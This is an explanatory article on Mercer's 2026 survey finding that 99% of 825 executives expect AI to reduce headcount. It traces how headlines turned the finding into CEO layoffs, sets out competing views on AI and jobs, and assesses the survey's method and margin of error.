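# Mercer's 2026 survey finding that 99% of executives expect AI to reduce headcount

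## What Mercer asked, whom it asked and how the headline changed it

In February 2026 the consultancy Mercer published the results of a worldwide survey about work. The web edition of the report, Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), bears the name of Mercer's parent company. It reports that 99% of the executives surveyed expected AI "to lead to at least some headcount reduction" within two years. The figure drew wide attention three months later in different wording, such as Gizmodo's headline *99% of CEOs Expect AI-Driven Layoffs in the Next Two Years*.

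The executives in Mercer's survey are members of the C-suite, a company's top executives, who include the chief executive officer (CEO) and the heads of finance and personnel. Headcount reduction is a fall in the number of people a company employs, however it happens. A layoff is one form of it, in which the employer dismisses people because it no longer wants them to do the job. Gizmodo's headline, which refers to CEOs and layoffs, therefore describes a narrower group expecting a harsher event than Mercer's sentence does.

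### Mercer and its yearly survey

Mercer advises employers on how to staff and organise their work, and on investments, health benefits and pensions. Its owner, Marsh, also sells insurance and risk services and management consulting, and has clients in 130 countries and annual revenue of about $27 billion. The parent was still called Marsh McLennan when Mercer (2024) announced the survey's 2024 edition. By early 2026 it had shortened its name to Marsh and was folding Mercer into the Marsh brand, so the report is on a Marsh website, while nearly all the press coverage credits Mercer.

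Mercer's Global Talent Trends was in its 11th year in 2026. The 2024 edition had more than 12,000 respondents from the same four groups as the new one: C-suite executives, human resources (HR) leaders, employees and investors. The report is aimed at companies that might hire Mercer. *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), the page where Mercer offers the report, lists what these readers will learn, starting with "how peers are redesigning work to blend human capability with automation". Marsh's *What's top of mind in 2026* (2026) offers four supplements, one for each of the "trends" into which Mercer divides its results.

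The first of those trends is about work redesign, Mercer's term for splitting jobs into tasks and redistributing them between people and machines. According to Marsh's *Reinvent for a human advantage* (2026), a company starts by asking what work it needs done, and breaks its existing jobs and workflows into tasks. For each task, it decides whether AI can substitute for a person, augment what the person does, or transform the task. It then combines the tasks into new roles and moves or retrains its staff to fill them. Mercer advises against starting from the existing jobs and looking for human work to eliminate. It also tells leaders to expect "significant dislocation of people" and to make sure they intend it and understand its consequences.

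The 99% figure appears in a report arguing that companies need to redesign work, and Mercer sells advice on how to do that. This doesn't make the number wrong, but the report is meant to persuade executives to reorganise, not to estimate how many jobs will go.

### Who answered, and when

An outside fieldwork provider collected the answers for Mercer through online surveys over one month in September and October 2025. The 11,825 respondents, whom Mercer describes as "nearly 12,000" in its publicity, were 9,250 employees, 1,650 HR leaders, 825 C-suite leaders and 100 investors. They came from 16 industries and what Mercer calls 16 "geographies".

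The 99% comes only from the 825 executives, about 7% of everyone who took part. People Matters, an HR news site, introduced the finding by citing all 12,000 participants, so a reader could easily think the 99% applies to all of them. If all 825 executives answered this question, and Mercer rounded to the nearest whole number without weighting the answers, then between 813 and 820 expected some reduction and between 5 and 12 did not. The web report gives the result but not the question or the answer options.

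Mercer published three other figures from the same executives that belong next to this one.

The web page puts the 99% under the same heading as another finding, that 98% of executives plan to change their organisation's design in the next two years. "Design" here mostly means structure. TechRadar's *'AI alone is not enough'*, which covers the report, lists simpler reporting lines, more central governance, self-organising teams and flatter hierarchies among the most common changes. A company can make most of these changes with the same number of people, though flattening a hierarchy usually means fewer managers.

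Mercer's press release of 25 February, *Investors say companies combining human and AI capabilities gain a competitive advantage* (2026), gives the other two figures. Sixty-five percent of executives expect AI to lead them to redeploy or reskill 11% to 30% of their workforce within two years. Redeploying employees means moving them to other work in the same organisation, and reskilling means training them, whether or not they move. Fifty-four percent of executives named talent scarcity, a shortage of people with the skills they want, as the top influence on their workforce plans.

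The 65% of executives who picked the range of 11% to 30% estimated roughly how much of the workforce AI will affect. The 99% figure includes no such estimate, since an executive who expects "at least some" headcount reduction could be expecting a company of ten thousand to cut one job.

Nearly all the executives expect to employ fewer staff, yet 54% say they can't find enough. Mercer calls this a "talent paradox" and attributes it to a mismatch of skills. AI may let a company do the same work with fewer people, while the new roles it creates require skills that few people have. The explanation is plausible and fits the 65%, since retraining current staff looks attractive when the right people are hard to hire. It also means that many of the executives behind the 99% probably expect to cut in some places and recruit in others, and a count of headcount reductions can't show the balance between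 the two.

### Layoff, attrition and redeployment

An insurer with 100 claims clerks might buy software that can do the work of ten of them. It could dismiss ten clerks, which would be layoffs. It could wait for ten to retire or resign and not replace them, which would be attrition. The payroll would still shrink by ten, but nobody would lose a job against their will. Or it could move ten clerks to its fraud department, which would be redeployment. The claims office would then be smaller, but the insurer would employ as many people as before.

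Executives who expect layoffs and those who expect only attrition can both truthfully say that they expect AI to lead to some headcount reduction, and Mercer's published wording doesn't separate them. An executive who expects only redeployment has no headcount reduction to report, but may well be among the 65%. Real companies will mix layoffs, attrition and redeployment, so the same executive can be counted in both figures.

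### From the January preview to the May headlines

Mercer released its results in stages. On 14 January 2026, as business leaders prepared to meet in Davos, it published a preview, *As organizations race to adopt AI in 2026* (2026), which covered one of the four trends and promised the full report for February. The preview gave no headcount figure. Its only number about job loss was that 40% of employees were worried about losing work to AI, up from 28% in 2024.

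The full report followed on 25 February. Mercer headlined its press release with a finding about investors, the smallest group in the survey with 100 respondents. The release includes the 98%, the 65% and the 54%, but not the 99%. Its closest statement is that with AI "organizations may need fewer people for the same work". The 99% appeared only in the full report, as part of the fourth of seven "key insights for senior leaders", which probably helps explain why journalists took so long to report it. A stored copy of the web page for Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026* shows that the sentence about headcount was already there before the May coverage.

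A burst of articles about the report appeared in late May. The technology site TechSpot covered it first, according to Wilkins's article for the website Futurism, *99 Percent of CEOs Are Preparing to Lay Off Workers*. TechRadar ran the story on 27 May, as did the news site IBTimes UK. The IBTimes UK article, *Workers Fear AI Layoffs After 99% of CEOs Back Aggressive Expansion Plans*, is so similar to the Futurism one that one must have been modeled on the other. Both open by setting aside the fear of superintelligent machines, credit TechSpot, and end with the question of how workers will respond to the dystopia.

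The report had been out for three months, and the executives' answers were seven or eight months old, when IBTimes UK said the survey had sent shockwaves through the corporate world "this month" and Wilkins called it new. Tom's Hardware wrote that 99% of CEOs "now expect" AI-driven layoffs, which suggests they changed their minds recently. The survey can't show such a change, because the executives answered before anything that happened between October 2025 and May 2026 could affect their views.

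### What changed on the way

The most common change, and the least harmful, was replacing "executives" with "CEOs". Gizmodo, Futurism, IBTimes UK, TechRadar and Tom's Hardware all did this, at least in their headlines. Mercer's web report gives one total for the whole C-suite and no separate count of chief executives, so readers can't work out a figure for CEOs. But at most a dozen of the 825 people disagreed, so the CEOs among them can't have differed much from the rest unless there were very few of them. If there were 100 CEOs, for example, and all the dissenters were CEOs, the share of CEOs who expected some reduction would still be at least 88%.

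Tech.co's *Study: 99% of CEOs Are Preparing for AI-Fueled Layoffs* is inconsistent about whom the 99% describes. It attributes the figure to "businesses" in its first lines and to CEOs a few paragraphs later, with a subheading about executives in between. "Businesses" is the least accurate of the three, because the figure is the share of surveyed individuals who hold an opinion, not the share of companies that have adopted a policy.

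Tom's Hardware also presented a report by Oliver Wyman, another consultancy, as confirmation of the trend. The source is apparently the survey in Oliver Wyman's *CEOs Convert Disruption Into Competitive Advantage* (2026), which did ask CEOs and got answers from 415 of them. Oliver Wyman and Mercer are both Marsh businesses, so the confirmation comes from a sister company. Some coverage confused the two surveys. TechRadar cited Mercer's data for the claim that workers up to about 27 might suffer most, while Gizmodo attributed a similar claim about early-career jobs to "yet another consulting firm".

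The most important change is from "headcount reduction" to "layoffs", because it makes executives who expect only to leave vacancies unfilled sound as if they expect to dismiss people. The words "at least some" are also gone, so readers can't tell that even the smallest reduction counts. In TechRadar's headline, CEOs are "getting ready for layoffs", and in a bullet point below it, business leaders are preparing to cut staff. Both could have used the wording of the article's first full sentence, in which executives expect headcount reductions, almost as Mercer put it. Most people who see an article see only the top of it, so they would miss the accurate wording.

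The change from expecting to planning is subtler. Gizmodo kept "expect" in its headline, but wrote in the article that the CEOs "are prepared for" layoffs. Futurism wrote that they are "preparing to lay off workers and replace them with AI". Nordqvist (2026) went furthest in *CEOs planning job cuts*, describing executives as "openly planning" for AI layoffs. Expecting something means forecasting it, and people often forecast things that they have not prepared for and may not want. A finance chief, for example, may assume that the company will need fewer people in two years because everybody else seems to assume so.

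Mercer is partly to blame for this misreading. It printed the 99% under the heading "Executives are planning near-term organizational design changes", and explained below that almost all organisations would undergo such changes, "including AI-related headcount reduction". A quick reader could conclude that headcount reduction is one of the changes executives are planning. The two statistics are more precise than the text around them, since one covers the design changes executives are planning and the other covers the reductions they expect.

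IBTimes UK combined the two figures differently. It reported that 98% of those polled are planning major restructuring "around AI" and that 99% expect "these changes" to result in layoffs. Mercer published no such causal link. Its 98% figure covers design changes of any kind, and its 99% figure is about the effect of AI.

Futurism and IBTimes UK also wrongly described the executives as all American. Wilkins wrote of "nearly 1,000 executives across the United States", and IBTimes UK of "nearly 1,000 US executives". Mercer surveyed people in 16 geographies. *投資は世界水準、成果は世界最下位級* (野石, 2026), written in Japanese by a consultant at Mercer Japan, reports that 50 of the 825 executives were in Japan, along with 100 of the HR leaders and 500 of the employees. An even split of the executives across the 16 geographies would put 51 or 52 in each. If Mercer set similar quotas elsewhere, the number of American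 executives may be closer to 50 than to 1,000, though Mercer may have sampled its largest markets more heavily.

The error matters because employers in much of the United States can dismiss staff quickly and at little cost, while the law in many other countries makes dismissal slower and more expensive, and so makes attrition more attractive. Executives in 16 different labour markets who expect a smaller workforce don't all expect to reach it in the same way, and American-style layoffs are a poor description of what some of them foresee.

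Some later coverage was at least as accurate as the first wave. On 9 September the Colombian business newspaper La República published *Casi todos los ejecutivos prevén recortes de personal por IA* ("Almost all executives foresee staff cuts due to AI"; Pinzón Lemos, 2026), a headline close to what Mercer wrote. The title of a Japanese post from the same month, *「AIで人員削減が生じる」と経営幹部の99%が予測* (野石, 2026), keeps both the executives and the headcount reduction. The post reports that a colleague at Mercer Japan suspects many of these forecasts are impressions with little basis, from executives who assume their own company will follow the trend everyone is talking about.

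### When the two years end

The executives Mercer surveyed were looking two years ahead from September or October 2025, so their forecast ends in the autumn of 2027. Press reports have tended to count the two years from the article's date instead. Nordqvist wrote on 4 June 2026 that the layoffs would come "within the next twenty-four months", which runs to June 2028. *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026), published by IBTimes UK on 21 June, put the later year in its headline. "By 2028" could mean before that year begins, which would be nearly right, but most readers will have understood it as two years from June 2026. That reading moves the end of a two-year forecast more than half a year later. By early December 2026, about fourteen of Mercer's twenty-four months had passed.

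## Four views of what the 99% figure means

Nobody knows yet whether the 825 executives were right, and people disagree about what their answer means. Some take the 99% as a warning from the people who will make the cuts. Others think almost nothing can be learned from it. A third view is that companies will blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Mercer itself expects job losses, but thinks companies will gain little unless they reorganise the work that remains.

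Apart from Mercer's own staff, most of the people quoted below were discussing AI and jobs in general rather than this survey, so their arguments apply to the 99% figure only indirectly.

### A warning from the people who decide

Executives approve vacancies, set budgets and order layoffs, so they know about a hiring freeze or a reorganisation before their staff do, and well before it affects employment statistics. Economists who forecast job losses have to guess how employers will behave, whereas Mercer asked the people who run them. If executives distort their answers at all, they probably understate the cuts for fear of alarming staff, unions and politicians. Nearly all of them expect cuts anyway, which seems worth taking seriously.

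Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is the best-known person to warn of such cuts. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. According to the article, he and others fear that business leaders will realise, almost all at once, how much they could save by using AI instead of people. Companies would stop creating new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally give the work of existing staff to AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves. Only the last step requires layoffs, so a company could shrink for a year or two by attrition alone without announcing it.

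The Axios journalists wrote that they had talked to scores of CEOs, and that every one was trying to work out how AI could displace workers "at scale", though "few want to admit this publicly". Axios itself asks its managers to explain why AI won't be doing a job before it approves the position. A rule like that can reduce headcount without dismissing anyone, and an executive who had adopted one could answer Mercer's question with some confidence. A few executives have been open about such expectations. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in January 2025 that his company would probably have an AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer.

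Amodei also argues that the losses might last. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, and the people they displaced moved to work the machines couldn't do. If AI can do most cognitive work, displaced workers have fewer kinds of work to move to. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if progress continues at its present rate, AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called "significant enduring job loss" a decent possibility and said that it might be intrinsic to the technology.

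Anthropic's policy paper on jobs (2026) supports rules to slow displacement if unemployment gets bad enough, but only if they bind every firm, because a firm that slows down alone will lose its market to competitors. An executive may therefore dislike the idea of cutting staff and still expect to do it.

The obvious objection is that Amodei sells the product he is warning about. He told Axios that people who dismiss the warnings as hype should ask themselves "what if they're right?" He also suggested that governments take perhaps 3% of the revenue each time someone pays to use a model, and pointed out that this was against his own financial interest. Such a proposal is unusual from someone who sells AI, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

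Amodei's forecast has also shifted. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), in Fortune, reports that by May 2026 he was invoking the Jevons paradox, in which something becomes cheaper to use and people may use so much more of it that total use rises. For jobs, this means that if AI does 90% of the work, the remaining 10% can expand to fill a person's whole day, with perhaps ten times the output. The following month Amodei was again warning of lasting losses. In September Anthropic published three scenarios for the American job market, which The National covered in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) still gave a five-year horizon in November, eighteen months after Amodei first mentioned one.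 Readers will tend to count the five years from each new article, much as they do with Mercer's two years.

Two pieces of research from the bank Goldman Sachs suggest why the warning could be right even though 2026 was quiet. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns, when they have to cut costs anyway and can dismiss people whose work they have already learned to automate. A few weeks later, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman expected the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last one more year, which would take it to about November 2027, just after Mercer's two-year period ends. If Goldman is right, most of the layoffs in the May headlines will come after that period, if they come at all.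 The executives could still be right about headcount, because a company that hires few people shrinks as others leave.

### A bar that almost any employer clears

David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, is one of the most prominent critics of the forecasts of mass job loss. "I'm not in the job apocalypse camp," he said on a Goldman podcast in January 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No 'job apocalypse'*). He argues that technology has been destroying jobs for decades while economies have created new ones, and says "It's no different this time". He had made the same case to CNN, calling the American economy "very nimble, very flexible" (Fortune, 2025). He cited Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, who expects some short-term dislocation but sees no evidence that long-term unemployment will settle at a higher level.

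Solomon reasons the same way about his own bank. Goldman is rebuilding six of its core processes around automation, including the checks it runs on new clients. If this works, he said, he doesn't think it "significantly lowers the number of people we have", because the bank can spend the savings on growth it previously couldn't afford. He also expects companies to take longer than people think to adopt AI, since changing how a large organisation works is hard.

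By June Solomon was a little less definite. The News International's *Goldman Sachs CEO says AI is changing work, not eliminating jobs* (2026) quotes him saying that Goldman's hiring will "contract a little" over the next three years. If that leaves the bank with slightly fewer employees, and AI is part of the reason, he could truthfully have given the same answer as 99% of Mercer's executives. Amodei, who thinks unemployment might reach 20%, could truthfully have given that answer too.

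The main reason to think the figure is not very informative is that it includes executives who expect AI to cut even one job. Almost every large employer reorganises something over two years, and nearly all are trying out AI, so few executives could rule out any job losses. The low bar also makes the near-unanimity less impressive, because executives who agree that there will be some effect may disagree by a factor of a hundred about its size.

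KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that publishes such surveys, has cautioned against taking their percentages literally. When it asked American CEOs about AI, more planned cuts in some areas than a year earlier, and more were also retraining staff and hiring people with AI skills. Asked how these answers fit together, KPMG's US chief executive, Tim Walsh, said, "You've got to discount the percentages", although he agreed with their direction (Lichtenberg, 2026, *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*). Walsh said interviewers had been asking him when KPMG would halve its workforce and stop recruiting on campuses, and that neither was happening.

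Other critics distrust the people who make the predictions. In June 2026 the computer science professor Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling" in an opinion piece for The New York Times. In an interview carried by Iowa PBS, he defined this as trying to convince their own customers that their products may cause massive devastation. In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report that says its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that companies that believe their warnings should stop work immediately and try to stop everyone else, and that those that don't are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few shareholders. He thinks they could sell useful AI products without predicting disaster.

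A third possibility, which Newport mocks with his Ford example, is that a company believes the harm is likely and would happen whether or not the company took part. This is roughly how Anthropic describes its position on jobs. The belief may be honest or convenient, but it isn't absurd. Newport was directly criticizing an Anthropic report on AI systems that improve themselves, and job losses were only part of his complaint.

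The HR press applied the phrase to staffing. In *What AI 'doom trolling' means for workforce planning*, Dunham (2026) wrote that the AI leaders who warned of mass displacement were speeding up the technology that would cause it. She noted that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both since softened their claims, but that HR departments still had to decide whether to plan for them. (Dunham overstated Amodei's original claim, which was about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, not half of all white-collar jobs.) In its May coverage of Mercer's survey, Gizmodo had already mentioned that some people dismiss talk of AI disruption as a sales tactic.

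Mercer sells advice, not AI, but executives are more likely to want that advice if they believe that all their peers expect AI to shrink their workforces. However, Mercer left the 99% figure out of its own publicity, which would be strange if the number were meant to frighten clients. Solomon's motives are also open to suspicion. Goldman was taking on about 2,400 to 2,500 interns in 2026, so he has his own reasons to sound reassuring about careers in banking.

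Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has less of a motive to play the threat down. In July he argued in an essay that AI had not yet significantly affected the American labour market, and said he didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. According to Lichtenberg, his explanation is that AI is "stubbornly jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem similar. Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's database, and complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their mistakes. McCrory did see weaker hiring of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI, and he allowed that the effects could be much larger if AI begins to automate innovation itself.

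Companies may also keep people whose work AI could do. Lichtenberg cites sceptics who say bosses keep employees for reasons that have little to do with output. A manager's status may depend on the size of the team, for example, or a company may want somebody to hold responsible when things go wrong. If this is common, executives who base their forecasts on what the technology can do will predict too many cuts.

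### Real cuts with AI as the excuse

AI washing means attributing job cuts to AI when they have other causes. The term comes from greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. People who make this charge accept that the cuts are real but dispute that AI is the reason for them.

A company that hired too many people during a boom, or whose sales are falling, might blame its layoffs on AI. Giving the real reason would mean admitting a mistake or a weakness, and investors might mark down its shares. Saying that AI now lets it do the same work with fewer people makes it look modern and efficient. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation, because almost every company uses some AI somewhere.

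Australian unions made the charge against Qantas in November 2026, after the airline announced it would cut 850 jobs and move some corporate functions overseas. Qantas described this as part of an AI-driven overhaul with the consultancy Accenture. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) quotes the Australian Services Union's accusation that the airline was "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". In the union's view, workers in cheaper countries were replacing the Australians. Both sides could be partly right if software simplifies a job enough for the company to move what is left of it abroad.

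In *The AI layoff narrative is missing the real story*, a TechRadar opinion piece, Murad Salikhov similarly argues that the hype about AI hides deeper structural problems in the financial technology industry. In *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Fortune, 2026, first published on The Conversation), Mark Ma points out that some companies are cutting jobs even though AI hasn't made them more productive.

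Ma's observation doesn't by itself prove that AI is an excuse. A company might cut staff now because it expects AI to do their work next year, or because it needs the money to pay for AI. In either case, the company could sincerely say it was cutting staff because of AI, even though AI had not taken over anyone's work. "AI-driven layoffs" and Mercer's phrase about AI leading to headcount reduction can cover both cases.

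Ravin Jesuthasan, who leads Mercer's Transformation Services business, is among those who complain of AI washing. He told Dunham that companies were attributing reductions to AI in their earnings reports when other factors might be involved. A couple of years ago, he said, investors might have cheered a CEO who talked about using AI to avoid hiring or to reduce headcount. He believes that investors have since become more sceptical, which would weaken the incentive for AI washing.

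Some companies have started to distance their layoffs from AI. Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026) summarises a review that Axios published in August. The heads of the online marketplace Etsy and the membership platform Patreon, and Microsoft's chief people officer, all rejected the idea that AI was directly replacing workers, but said it was changing the skills they needed, their operations or how people worked. At the same time, American employers as a whole were still naming AI as a major cause of their announced cuts.

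People on opposite sides can use these denials as evidence. Those who suspect AI washing will say that the companies have stopped using an excuse that no longer works, while those who agree with Amodei will say that executives are playing AI down, as Axios said they would. Both accusations could be true, since a chief executive may stress AI when talking to shareholders and avoid the subject when talking to staff. Public statements are therefore a poor guide to the cause, whether executives blame AI or deny its role.

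A better test is to ask the company what work AI has taken over. The layoff-tracking firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour data company Lightcast give this advice in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), because an employer that cites AI should have a plan that names the work AI changes. A company that has automated its invoicing can describe how invoices used to reach customers and how they do now, which is harder for a company that has only had a bad year.

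If AI washing is common, some executives may have attributed to AI the reductions they already expected for other reasons, in the survey just as in an earnings report. The cuts would then arrive more or less as forecast, and newspapers would count them as confirmation, even if AI had little to do with them. Mercer's respondents had less reason to pretend than a chief executive addressing shareholders, because Mercer publishes only totals, but people can come to believe an explanation they have given often enough.

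### Mercer's view: jobs will go, but the gains come from redesign

Mercer's argument is about how companies make money from AI, not whether the 99% figure is good or bad news about jobs. It claims that most companies don't yet make money from AI, which Marsh attributes to their adding it to old ways of working. Mercer's chief executive, Pat Tomlinson, said in the press release that "realizing a true return on AI investments depends on intentionally redesigning work". Ilya Bonic, who heads Mercer's Career business, said that leaders had the vision and the technology, and that the challenge now was "execution at scale".

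Jesuthasan applied the same idea to the warnings from AI companies. He thought they showed what could happen if employers were careless, an outcome he called "not inevitable, but possible." He told Dunham that "the burden of action is on the user" and that chief HR officers should think about the communities their companies operate in as well as the current workforce. This puts him between Amodei, who suspects that lasting job loss may be built into the technology, and Solomon, who trusts the economy to adapt.

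Mercer applies this argument by planning by task instead of by job. "These technologies don't play out with entire jobs," Jesuthasan said. The earlier example of an insurer with 100 claims clerks shows the difference, assuming each clerk works 40 hours a week.

| Task | Hours per clerk now | What AI does | Hours per clerk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying details from forms | 4 | Substitutes: software reads the forms | 0 |
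| Assessing ordinary claims | 16 | Augments: software drafts, the clerk decides | 12 |
| Looking for fraud | 8 | Transforms: software screens every claim, the clerk investigates the suspicious ones | 8 |
| Talking to claimants | 12 | Nothing | 12 |
| Total | 40 | | 32 |

When the insurer looks at tasks, it finds that AI saves each of its 100 claims clerks eight hours a week. That adds up to 800 hours, the working time of 20 full-time clerks, so the insurer can now handle its claims with 80 people. If it asked only whether AI can do a clerk's whole job, the answer would be no, and it might conclude that nothing will change. McCrory's observation that Claude can't do all the tasks of any occupation is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because an employer can need fewer people even when AI can't do everything they do.

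The insurer still has to decide what to do with the time AI frees. Besides layoffs, attrition and redeployment, it could keep all 100 clerks where they are and handle 25% more claims, if it can sell enough policies to generate them. Splitting the work into tasks shows how much time AI frees, but not which option the insurer should choose. Amodei described the same decision in May. "Companies have a choice," he said, according to Fortune (2026). He said they can do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with what they have, which "requires creativity".

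Mercer wants companies to retrain and redeploy people, and argues that doing so is in their own interest. The skills that AI makes more valuable are scarce, and Mercer reports that 59% of HR leaders called attracting people with vital digital skills their top difficulty. A company that dismisses existing staff also loses their knowledge of how it works. Frightened employees are less productive, and less likely to help a company find out which parts of their work a machine could do. Marsh therefore tells leaders to be open about what AI can and can't do, involve employees in the redesign, make time for learning during working hours, and measure redeployment along with productivity. Jesuthasan adds that companies need explicit guardrails so that they don't give up long-term talent for short-term savings.

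By Mercer's own figures, many companies aren't ready for this. Executives most often expected a return from redesigning work to include AI (63%), while HR leaders put improving the employee experience first. Only 32% of executives thought their workforce could effectively combine human and machine capabilities. Gizmodo turned the 32% figure into a subheading saying that CEOs don't think humans and machines can coexist at work. Mercer reads it as a skills shortage, which is a reason to train people.

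Mercer's evidence that investors agree is weaker than it sounds. Jesuthasan cited the finding that 97% of investors would think less favourably of a company that failed to adopt "agile, skills-powered talent models", but Mercer surveyed only 100 investors. The question was also about a style of management that Mercer recommends, and an investor who approves of it may be just as pleased when a company cuts its payroll.

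A harder problem with redeployment is that the company needs suitable jobs to move people into. The insurer's fraud department may have room for five more clerks but not for 20, and the company's vacancies may be for software engineers. Mercer concedes that badly managed reskilling and redeployment can make talent shortages worse. Anthropic also urges firms to decide in advance how they will use the time AI frees, "rather than defaulting to headcount reductions". But it describes the evidence on traditional government retraining as mixed, with better results from short programmes tied to particular employers and sectors, and warns that retraining and job matching may fail if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. It also proposes tax credits for companies that keep workers and move them into substantially different roles, which suggests that it doesn't expect advice alone to be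 enough.

### Five questions that divide them

The four views agree on more than the headlines suggest. Amodei, Solomon and Jesuthasan all expect AI to disrupt some jobs, and none of them claims to know how many will go within Mercer's two years. They differ on five questions:

1. What do the answers measure? They are worth a good deal if executives were reporting what they knew about their own companies, and much less if they were repeating what everyone around them was saying.
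2. How large are the cuts? A few unfilled vacancies at Goldman Sachs and the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would both count as "at least some headcount reduction".
3. What causes them? AI may be doing the work, or companies may be cutting to pay for AI or in the hope that it will work. It may also be cover for weak sales, overhiring or offshoring.
4. Who bears them? Amodei and McCrory both consider young people in exposed occupations the most vulnerable. Many of those people would never appear in a count of layoffs, because nobody would have hired them in the first place.
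5. Do they pay? Amodei's scenario depends on companies saving money when they replace people. Mercer thinks they will gain little without redesigning the work, and a company that finds this out after its layoffs may have to hire again.

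## Whether the survey's method can support a figure of 99%

Mercer's method can show that nearly all the executives who answered expect AI to reduce headcount at least a little. It can't show that the share among executives in general is 99% rather than, say, 93%. The sample of 825 is large enough, but there are bigger problems with the question, which the web edition of the report doesn't print, and with how the executives came to be in the sample.

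### The question and the answer options

The web edition omits the question and answer options for the 99% figure. Marsh may have left them out only to save space, since it offers a printable version of the report and four supplements as separate downloads, but the web edition includes such details for other results. It quotes the statement employees saw, that job loss due to AI was "one of my biggest concerns about the future of work", and notes that HR leaders and executives picked their priorities from lists of 22.

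Mercer reports the 99% figure only in a summary sentence, without specifying whose headcount will fall. The surrounding text suggests that the executives were thinking of their own organisations. If the question was about companies in general, an executive who expected no change at their own company could have said yes after reading about layoffs elsewhere. It is also slightly unclear whether the question was about AI alone. TechRadar wrote that executives expect reductions from "AI and automation", a phrase Mercer uses in some of its other results. If the question used it too, the 99% could include executives who expect cuts from other automation, such as a supermarket's self-checkout tills.

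Mercer probably asked the executives to choose from a list of percentage bands, judging by how it reports the question about redeployment and reskilling. The published range for executives is 11% to 30% of the workforce, while Marsh's *Leap forward with insight* (2026) gives 11% to 20% for HR leaders. If both groups saw the same list, the executives' range combines two neighbouring bands. Mercer may likewise have reached 99% by adding up every band above zero. The words "at least some" fit this explanation, but they would also fit a yes-or-no question.

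The table shows what adding up the bands could hide, using two invented sets of executives' answers chosen from the same five options.

| Expected headcount reduction | Mild answers | Severe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 5% | 90% | 10% |
| 6% to 10% | 6% | 20% |
| 11% to 20% | 2% | 40% |
| More than 20% | 1% | 29% |
| Share expecting "at least some" | 99% | 99% |

If we use the midpoint of each band, and 25% for the top one, the average expected reduction is just under 4% in the mild case and about 15% in the severe one. At a company with 10,000 employees, that is roughly 370 jobs or 1,500, but both cases would produce the same headline.

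If Mercer used bands, it knows which of these is closer to the truth. It published the share of executives who expect a substantial amount of redeployment, but for headcount it published the share who expect any reduction at all. If most of the headcount answers had also been between 11% and 30%, Mercer could have reported a much more striking result, so perhaps most were lower. This is weak evidence, because a consultancy that recommends retraining may not want to advertise deep cuts.

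The list may also have had no option for growth. An executive who thought AI would enlarge the company would have had to choose "none" or skip the question. The World Economic Forum's *Chief People Officers Outlook* (2026) prints its answer options, which include "No change", so readers can see what respondents could choose. The choice of question can also reverse a result. *Most business leaders expect AI to grow workforces, not shrink them* (Tilo, 2026) covers a survey whose headline result is the opposite of Mercer's. Both results could be right, since a company can lose 50 jobs to AI and add 80 because of it.

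### A tiny margin of error

Only about 8 of the 825 executives expected no reduction. The textbook margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.99 × 0.01 / 825) ≈ 0.0068

or about 0.7 percentage points. That gives a range of 98.3% to 99.7%. The formula is a little rough for percentages so close to 100, and a better one, the Wilson interval, gives 98.1% to 99.5%. With either formula, the luck of the draw would hardly matter if Mercer had picked its executives at random.

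Mercer almost certainly didn't draw a random sample. To do so, it would have needed something like a list of every top executive in 16 geographies, and each executive would have needed a known chance of selection. The 1.96 in the margin-of-error formula is based on how much results vary between random samples. Marsh's method note mentions only online surveys through an outside provider. Such providers usually use a non-probability panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, generally for money or vouchers. Executives who never join a panel have no chance of taking part. A bigger sample doesn't solve this, because panel members can differ from other executives in the same way however many are surveyed.

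Biased recruitment could easily explain a few points of the 99%, but it could hardly have produced near-unanimity from a divided population. Suppose that 97% of all executives expect AI to reduce headcount. To make up 99% of the sample, they would have to be about three times as likely to take part as other executives. That is easy to believe, since people who think AI matters are probably keener to answer questions about it. If the true share were 90%, they would have to be 11 times as likely to take part, because the odds would have to rise from 9 to 1 among all executives to 99 to 1 in the sample. If executives were evenly divided, those who expect a reduction would have to be 99 times as likely to take part.

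### Countries and companies

Mercer seems to have set the same quota of executives in most places. It surveyed 50 in Japan, and Bizcommunity's *Mercer's 2026 talent report* (2026) gives 50 executives and 500 employees for South Africa. Education21's *Mercer’s Global Talent Trends 2026 Report on India* (2026) gives only a total for India, 650 people, which equals the combined number of executives, HR leaders and employees in Japan. If 15 of the 16 geographies had 50 executives each, the remaining one had 75.

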